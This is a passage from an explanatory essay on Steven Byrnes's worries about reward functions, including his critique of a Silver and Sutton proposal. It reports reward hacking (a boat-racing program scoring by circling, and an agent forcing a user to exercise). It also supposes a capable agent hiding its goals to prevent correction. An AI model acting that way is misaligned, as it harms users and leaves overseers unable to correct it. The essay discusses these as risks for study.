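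The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton have proposed one way to make that connection. As Byrnes understands their plan, a machine's reward would combine many measurements, such as a user's weight or a company's profits, and user feedback would adjust how much each one counts. This resembles the view that people acquire rewards through praise. Byrnes objects that adjusting the combination doesn't help if every possible combination would reward something terrible when a powerful agent maximised it. For example, an agent rewarded for a user's fitness might force the user to exercise.

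Engineers normally deal with such problems as they appear. When a program playing a boat-racing game scored points by driving its boat in circles, they could change the scoring. Byrnes expects this to work until an agent is good enough at planning to foresee the correction and prevent it, perhaps by hiding its goals. After that, a mistake in the reward function might be impossible to fix.

He still thinks a suitable reward function probably exists, partly because some very capable people are kind. He is pessimistic about whether anyone will find it in time, because he thinks no proposal he knows of is adequate, including his own. The fact that people have good values shows that at least one combination of reward function and upbringing can produce them, but not how far an engineer could depart from that combination and still get the same result.
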